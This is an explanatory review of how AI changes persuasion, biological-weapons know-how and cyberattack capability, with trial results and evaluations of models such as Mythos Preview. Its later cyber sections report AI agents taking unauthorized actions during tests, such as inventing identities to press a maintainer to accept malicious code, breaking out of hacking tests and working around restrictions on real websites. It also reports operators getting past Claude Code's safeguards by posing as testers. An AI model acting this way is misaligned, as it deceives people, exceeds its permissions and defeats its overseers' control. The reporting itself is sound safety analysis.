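Tadepalli argues from this and from recent events that the superhuman persuasion seen in experiments has not carried over to politics. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He adds that the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached almost nobody, and that some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

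The evidence on replies to campaign texts supports his argument better than the election results do. Most of the $187 million paid for advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. A four-point polling error is too large to reveal an effect of a few hundred votes per million texts. OpenAI's report dates from 2024, before models had surpassed skilled persuaders. Still, if chatbots were changing election results, campaigns would have good reason to boast about it, and the companies that sell the service mostly boast about how many conversations they hold.

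Experiments during real campaigns had given more cause for worry. Simon describes a 2025 study in *Nature* in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations moved their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. The Spokesman-Review reported that one Trump supporter told the chatbot that Kamala Harris was starting to look trustworthy and "i might just vote her instead". But these people, too, had agreed to take part. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told the newspaper that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

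Scarce attention protects elections better than it protects people from fraud. An election campaign needs to change many minds and keep them changed until voting day, while a fraudster needs only a few victims to act immediately, even if they regret it later. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 study volunteers. Of those who received emails that an AI had researched and written by itself, 54 percent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts and far above the 12 percent for generic spam. Clicking a link does not always lead to theft, but the AI had done the research on each target, the laborious step that Herley expected to keep such attacks rare.

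Getting people's attention is also no obstacle when their job includes listening to the machine. An engineer who supervises an AI system reads its reports every day, and a minister's adviser may ask it for a summary every morning. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a reply to sceptics on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a system would gain influence by being useful and right for months and by controlling what information people see, so it might not need to be very good at arguing. The experiments on persuading strangers can't confirm or refute this, because none of them lasted long enough or gave the AI that kind of position. It is somewhat reassuring that the quiz takers stopped trusting Claude after catching it in a deception, but this result applies only when people detect the deception.

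### Misuse so far

In the best-documented case of covert persuasion, a University of Zurich team disclosed in 2025 that it had secretly run AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft summary, the team reported that its comments changed minds several times as often as those of ordinary users, but after protests it did not publish the study. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examined the accounts' persuasive tactics. The forum was among the easiest places online to persuade people, because everyone who posts there has asked to hear the other side. Even so, its users apparently did not notice for months that they were arguing with machines.

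Political and commercial operations have been less impressive. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the watchdog group the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Such accounts post short messages to people who scroll past, but models are more persuasive in conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

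Propaganda could do more harm when a model delivers it in conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for it or against it. They report in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy also rated it as more informative and came away with more trust in AI.

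In the same experiments, instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed the effect on people it had already misled. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and a propagandist can choose a model without them.

Listeners can also protect themselves if they know what the machine is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of notice on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made little difference, but telling them that it was trying to persuade them weakened its effect on every issue. Requiring chatbots to state their purpose may therefore do more good than requiring them to identify themselves as AI. Legitimate campaigns could easily comply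 with such a rule, but fraudsters would ignore it, so their victims would still have to suspect the purpose for themselves.

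## Laboratory know-how: a barrier that has partly held

Unlike persuasion, making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. Some scholars of these weapons have long argued that the difficulty of this work protects the public more than secrecy about the science does. Papers and genetic sequences are easy to find, but tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, is much harder to get because people usually learn it beside someone who already has it. If these scholars are right, a machine that answers questions removes only part of the barrier.

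### Programmes with money and documents

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that such intangible factors had held back weapons programmes of every size. Her 2014 book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors invested. Living organisms react to small differences in handling and behave unpredictably, so a written procedure that works for its author may fail for everyone else.

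In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the physician Amesh Adalja (2015) credits Kathleen Vogel, who also studied how weapons scientists work, with a similar argument about tacit knowledge. Audiences used to ask him why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if it was as easy as he said, and he had no answer that satisfied him until he read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists when it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but investigators never identified anyone those weapons had harmed. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed people with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Staff at the Soviet Union's Stepnogorsk factory received written procedures for an anthrax weapon that scientists elsewhere had already developed, but they still needed years, and help from people who had worked on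 the original, to produce it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought secrecy made the problem worse. Scientists learn from colleagues who can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. A covert programme has to limit who talks to whom, which cuts its staff off from such colleagues.

These cases suggest that money and documents are not enough to make such weapons, although poor management and politics also explain some of the failures. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 fit this pattern, since the FBI concluded that their sender was an experienced scientist at an army laboratory. Still, the need for tacit knowledge does not stop everyone. The Soviet programme eventually made weapons, and an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people.

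### A quiz for virologists

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions like those a virologist might put to a more experienced colleague after an experiment has failed. Each question offers several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the correct ones. Virologists who could search the web and answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent and beat 94 percent of them.

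The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as covering practical methods that could be used for good or bad purposes, but leaving out explicitly hazardous material. In the version it describes, 172 of the 279 questions include an image. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the rest, so those questions are no easier for people.

The result is good evidence that a machine can learn some of what scholars had called tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes "weak" tacit knowledge as judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't. It distinguishes this from somatic knowledge, such as muscle memory, and from communal knowledge, which only a group as a whole has. A model trained on text can learn much of the weak kind from scattered papers, manuals and forum posts.

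But the questions came from experts, who had already noticed the problem and chosen the relevant details to describe. A novice has to do both, then tell good advice from bad and carry it out. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a later set of tests for AI agents, makes the related point that expert-level answers do not show whether a model can do multi-step work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched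 off.

The participants had five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no procedures, and no human could advise them. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6 percent). To get more information from so few successes, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

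| Measure | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as counted | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

All three intervals include 1, so AI may have made no difference, but they also include a doubling. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence of no effect, though the trial does make a very large effect from these models unlikely.

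The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across four tasks.

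Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models often had only a beginner's description to work from, or none. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

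The models available to the novices included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94 percent of virologists on the quiz. The two results are compatible because the quiz tested whether o3 could answer an expert's question, while the trial tested whether a beginner could ask a useful question and act on the answer.

The trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during sessions, and a determined person might practise for longer than eight weeks. The models were also old by late 2026. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended.

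### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many readers took the trial to confirm that beginners lack the manual skill for laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause. The DNA task began with a planning step that required choosing the right components and method but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, and 12 of them finished the task, an apparent success rate of 21 percent at the bench.

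But many of the 56 had requested several components, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The models' advice was often incorrect, so some participants failed before their manual skill mattered.

Of the 29 people who started with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. So correct advice might have helped a good deal in this task without making most beginners succeed.

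Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions better. The researchers work at SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, and at the research institute RAND. Both organisations study biological threats, but the recount is hard to dismiss because it is based on notebooks that record what people actually used.

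Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps novices more with planning than with bench work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a trial of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues estimated a much lower ratio, 1.42, for a typical laboratory task. Some of the difference may come from newer models, but computer-based tasks also leave out bench work, where much of the difficulty lies.

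Machines can do some bench work too. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. A robot can do routine steps for a beginner who lacks the manual skill, though someone still has to obtain it, set it up and notice when it fails.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under the definition Anthropic used when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

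In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the model in the first category but not the second. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Over the year, Anthropic had become less confident about the upper threshold. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5, it called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

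The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the trial, which found no significant help for beginners. The company was judging models more than a year newer, and it has to choose safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week experiment on each release. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results to estimate the worst case.

Anthropic asked people to work with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on demanding scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature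 and analysing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was or relied on papers with little relevance.

The time savings are based on estimates of what people would have done without help, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but he doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. He also wanted Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

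At the lower threshold, Anthropic no longer relies on its models being incapable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations that want the more permissive Mythos for biomedical research have to apply. This arrangement protects the public only as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the model or offers an equally capable one without safeguards.

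### Two forecasts about beginners

People who think the barrier is real point out that physical skill is hard to learn from text. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and include a feel for delicate procedures that current AI training does not capture. According to a summary of an interview by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought AI did not overcome the barrier, because new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. Working scientists' experience gives this view some support. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

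Expert judgement also seems hard to replace. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not used it. A laboratory's decision is not always the only good one, so the score may understate the agents' judgement.

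If this side is right, better models will keep improving plans and quiz scores, but few beginners will finish the practical work, and most of the benefit will go to people who already have training.

Jia and colleagues, also at SecureBio, think the argument lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual contest in engineering organisms. However, those students mostly had teachers, which Olvera thinks a lone beginner lacks.

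The trial supports each side in part. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. But almost nobody completed the whole core sequence. James Revill and Jefferson had argued before modern chatbots that information technology was already eroding some tacit knowledge, and the participants' preference for YouTube is consistent with that. The trial therefore compared AI with an internet that had already lowered the barrier, so its ratios measure only what AI added.

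People who think the barrier is eroding expect a repeat of the trial with current models to find a larger benefit, especially in tasks that depend on planning. But if only 6 or 7 percent of the control group again finished, 153 people would be too few to reliably detect a doubling of that rate, so the researchers would need more participants or more time.

Both sides should worry about people with training, who can judge a model's advice and carry it out. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). An AI adviser could ease the isolation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw in covert programmes, since staff could ask it about a failure without telling a colleague. But they would be disclosing the failure to the company that runs the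 model, unless they ran their own copy.

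## Code writing: from safe career to source of attacks

Growing a virus takes equipment and practical skill, while a program, once written, runs on any suitable computer. A machine that writes code well therefore avoids most of the physical obstacles that held back novices in the laboratory.

In the 2010s hardly anyone saw machines learning to write code as a danger, because people expected programming to remain a safe career. Frey and Osborne's classifier placed application developers among the workers in the United States who were safest from automation. Code.org, a charity that started in 2013, enlisted Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg to tell children to learn to code, and Barack Obama urged them to make a video game instead of just buying one. In 2014 England made computing compulsory from the age of five. In 2019 Joe Biden, then running for president, said that anyone who could work down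 a mine could learn to program.

Official forecasts supported the advice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of software developers to grow by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, twice the rate for all jobs. But it soon forecast a decline in the number of "computer programmers", who mostly turn other people's designs into code, because employers could send that work to countries with lower wages. The forecast for developers held up through 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the bureau still expected 15 percent growth for developers and software testers over the following decade.

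### From short exercises to a day's work

In 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model trained on public code. Its developers tested it on 164 short exercises, each asking for one small piece of a program. Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model it came from, solved none. With 100 attempts at each exercise, Codex solved 70.2 percent at least once. The developers concluded that Codex did not make malicious software much easier to write, but they expected stronger models to do so.

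Real programming involves finding one's way around thousands of files that other people wrote. In 2023 a Princeton-led team collected 2,294 problems from public software projects, and the best model they tested fixed 2 percent of them.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, that length was about an hour for the best models. A year later, METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, by METR's measure, the length has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would grow from an hour to a full working day in about 13 months.

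### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best evidence that this has reduced employment concerns the youngest developers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied the records of ADP, which runs payroll for millions of Americans. By July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had held steady or grown. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell even relative to that of their colleagues at the same firm, so a bad year at particular companies can't explain the whole difference. Two Harvard economists, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, found a similar pattern at companies that had adopted generative AI, which mostly stopped hiring juniors but did not dismiss the ones they had.

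Other economists point out that the slump started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. American job adverts for developers peaked in early 2022, months before its release. Interest rates began to rise that March, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change made firms deduct the cost of developing software over five years. Comparing workers within a firm only partly deals with this objection, because a firm that stops expanding for any reason usually keeps its experienced developers and stops recruiting graduates.

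Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Their data end before models could reliably do an hour's programming, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about agents. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the Americans whose work AI could most easily do, but they found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in such occupations. The latter result was barely statistically significant.

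AI has probably reduced the hiring of junior developers, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of interest rates and overhiring. J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, suggested in February 2026 that AI replaces beginners, whose knowledge comes from books, and helps experienced workers, whose knowledge comes from practice. If he is right, the advice to learn to code was good for people who took it in 2013 but much riskier for those who took it in 2021.

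Whatever happens to these jobs, the risk of attack depends on who else can now use the skill.

### One skill with two uses

Suppose a bookshop's website calculates each bill as price × quantity. A customer who orders −3 copies of a $20 book gets a bill for −$60, so the shop pays her $60. The programmer can prevent this with one extra line that rejects negative numbers, but first has to realise that somebody might type one, and a thief needs the same insight to exploit the flaw.

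A vulnerability is a security flaw in software. Finding one requires working out what a program actually does rather than what its author intended, which programmers do every day when they look for ordinary bugs. Writing an exploit, which uses a flaw to do harm, is usually programming too. Programmers and attackers can also both tell quickly and clearly whether their work has succeeded, by running tests or trying the break-in.

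Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the attack skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model the company announced in April 2026, to the model's strong coding and reasoning. The company had not trained the model specifically to attack software. Its security team called the skills "a downstream consequence" of general improvements and said the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws (quoted in Rathod, 2026). Outside measurements fit this account. According to Help Net Security, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that its estimates of progress in hacking were consistent with METR's for ordinary software work.

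However, models could find vulnerabilities before they could reliably exploit them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. When Anthropic had the model write exploits for Firefox flaws it had found, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anyone writing a threat model that March could reasonably have treated this inability as a barrier to attacks. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

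A company that wants to sell a model that is better at programming can't easily avoid making it better at breaking into computer systems too. The company can train the model to refuse requests for attacks and restrict who may use it, but these safeguards have to work every time, whereas a model without the skill wouldn't need them.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In the weeks before the announcement, its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

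The developer Simon Willison looked up the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity but thought the caution justified. The age of these flaws suggests that scarcity had been protecting the software, since few people could have found the flaws and those people were busy with other things.

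Stories about old bugs show what a model can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds, which two new tests measured. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of results, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the institute's own tests.

| Test | Mythos Preview | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
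| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 21 of 41 | No other model in the same set-up had one |
| ExploitGym: working exploits | 157 of 898 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI: expert-level hacking tasks | 73% | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
| AISI: full attack on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had finished it |

ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the repair, and has to write an attack. A computer then checks how far the attack gets through 16 steps, the last of which is to run any code the attacker likes. One model other than Mythos Preview reached the last step on 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary set of tools. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee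 and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

The ExploitGym tasks cover a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, and allow two hours each. They are easier in one respect, because the researchers turned off security features that normally hinder attacks. Mythos Preview still failed more than four-fifths of them. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

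AISI's results have the advantage of coming from outside the company. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But no one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, and that nobody could yet tell whether it could attack well-defended ones.

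### Eight months later

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the first version had failed to do, in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

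AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, that imitates a firm with valuable research to protect. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate flaws for the model to find, and its designers followed much of the standard security advice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the network's first use.

| OpenAI model, with safeguards off | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median cost |
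|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the costs and the fastest time, 5 hours and 18 minutes. These models all came out within about four months of each other, so a test result can go out of date faster than many companies plan a security upgrade.

The price of an attack matters as much as its success rate. Herley argued that most possible attacks never happen because they cost more than they earn. If a failed run costs about as much as a successful one, an attacker who gets in once in 100 tries must steal $16,800 to break even. He would still have to turn access into money, which these tests did not measure.

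Zero Energy was also easier to break into than a real company. It had no security staff, cloud systems or ordinary users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design Zero Energy, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

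Models still fail to attack some targets successfully. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware, with tasks at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 percent success rate on hard tasks, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any tasks at the elite level.

For now, the developers' safeguards also keep most people from using the strongest models this way. But anyone can download open models and run them without safeguards, and AISI found that the best of these hack about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach the Zero Energy level of skill during 2027.

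### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies were using AI in attacks before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify the account.

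Amazon described a less sophisticated case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker found no new flaws and relied on weak passwords and login pages that anyone on the internet could reach. When a network was well protected, the attacker gave up and tried an easier one. Basic precautions still worked, but AI had removed the protection that careless organisations once got from the shortage of people skilled enough to attack them.

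Programmers can also let attackers in by accident when they use code that a model has written. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on Codex, 89 tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. About 40 percent of the resulting programs contained a vulnerability. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tested more than 100 models on similar tasks in 2025 and found flaws in 45 percent of them, with newer models doing no better. The rate in everyday code is probably lower, because both tests used tasks where mistakes are likely. Neither test included human programmers for comparison. The greater change may be that people who cannot program can now publish software. They can put a customer database online and have no way of noticing that strangers can read it.

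### Attacks that nobody ordered

In these cases a person chose the target or the task, but in August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had done harm on their own initiative while it was testing their hacking skills. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the tests gave them access to real outside systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed cases in which their models broke out of hacking tests.

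In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One of the company's smaller models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

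A weak agent that runs into a restriction usually fails and stops, so its developers may not discover that it would have looked for a way around. As agents get better at programming, they find more workarounds, and developers have to rely on instructions to stop behavior that the agents previously lacked the skill to carry out.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same skill, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The project later expanded. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*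 (2026), the company let business customers have their code scanned by a newer model, Mythos 5, without giving them direct access to it.

Organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it have gained a great deal. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports that businesses used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks.

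Open-source projects have had a harder time. The table combines figures from that update, a message to the security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
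| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because Anthropic's six outside security firms couldn't check them fast enough.

Some reports describe flaws that don't exist, so the backlog is smaller than it looks. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. It had sent 1,129 such reports by May and 3,225 by November. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If the same share of all the unchecked reports were wrong, the backlog would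 still be about 2,650 flaws, well above the figure for May. Experts have examined curl's code unusually closely, so its share of false alarms may be higher than average.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs and calls the result a staggering failure. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Garrity counted the flaws that Anthropic's register lists as fixed, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair. Neither figure covers what companies such as Microsoft repair quietly in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products at the end of Garrity's article.

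Garrity's argument about accuracy is stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real flaws, but those firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the total, and the figure counts duplicates as successes. His other main argument is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which he thinks suggests the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had found and repaired them first, so this is weak evidence. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security expert, complained in June that there was "something fishy" about the low number of patches, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The company has since published much more data, but the number of patches is still low.

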